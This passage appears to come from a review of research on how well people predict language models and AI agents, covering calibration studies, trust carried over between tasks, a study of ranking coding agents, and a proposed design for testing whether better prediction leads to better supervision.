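GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the scores at 99% range only from 0.379 to 0.392. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. For every model, people would apparently give those questions about a 60% chance of being answered correctly, so they misjudge GPT-4's errors only slightly more than Alpaca's. Because of the division, making fewer errors also barely improves a model's score at this threshold. A cautious user could therefore receive fewer wrong answers from GPT-4 than from a smaller model.

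The individual failures may reveal more about how people generalise. Llama-2 correctly worked out a footballer's position after a series of swaps, and people became more confident that it would solve another puzzle of this kind. It got the second one wrong, although the wording was almost the same. Omar's method depends on similar situations leading to similar behaviour, but a language model may respond differently to questions that look alike to a person.

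People also carry their expectations of an AI from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used what appeared to be one AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers had written its outputs in advance and fixed its accuracy in each task. If people rated its accuracy 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. Whether they accepted the AI's output depended mainly on these estimates.

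Some carry-over between tasks is reasonable, since a system that is reliable at one task may be reliable at others. It becomes a problem when the tasks differ as much as grammar and travel, and it is worse when people are slow to correct their expectations. Both this experiment and Vafa and colleagues' survey measured whether people expect an AI to be right. Knowing whether an AI will be right helps people decide where to use it, but someone who estimates its accuracy perfectly may still not know what it will do when it is wrong.

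### Agents that run on language models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people a language-model agent's past actions and asked them to predict its next one, though one may exist, since the literature is growing fast. In the household simulator Jha and colleagues used, only algorithms predicted what the language-model agents would do.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) comes closest to testing this, in a study of 16 people who use AI agents to write software. Each participant supplied a recording of one of their sessions. The researchers' software used the recording to simulate that user working with three other agents, for up to three turns each. Participants predicted how they would rank the three agents, then read the new sessions without knowing which agent had produced which, and ranked the agents.

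Fourteen of the 16 participants changed their ranking of the three agents after seeing them work, and ten changed their first choice. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so if the predictions had been unrelated to the later rankings, we would expect about 13 people to change their ranking and 11 to change their first choice. Participants therefore predicted their later rankings about as well as random guessing would. Twelve said they had learned that a smaller and cheaper model was good enough for their session.

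These recordings evidently affected people's choices, but the study can't show that the choices improved, because nobody checked which agent was best for each participant. Three turns are also a small part of a long programming job. The simulated users were imperfect substitutes for the participants, who marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

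Even a good observer may find AI agents hard to predict. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability (2026)*, which evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks, reports that more accurate models are still inconsistent from one run to the next and sensitive to how a request is worded. Suppose an agent that has just fixed a bug runs the tests 60% of the time and declares the job finished the other 40%. An observer who knew this would predict that it runs the tests and be right 60% of the time. Someone who had seen one recording and expected the agent to repeat it would be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

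A prediction test should score people on how often an agent takes each action from a given point, not on whether they guess a single recorded action. Researchers could stop a session, let the agent continue from that point 20 times, and ask people how often it will run the tests, edit another file, ask for permission or stop. Some sessions should reach a point where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The same participants could then decide when to let the agent continue alone. Comparing their predictions with those decisions would test whether people who predict an agent better also supervise it better.
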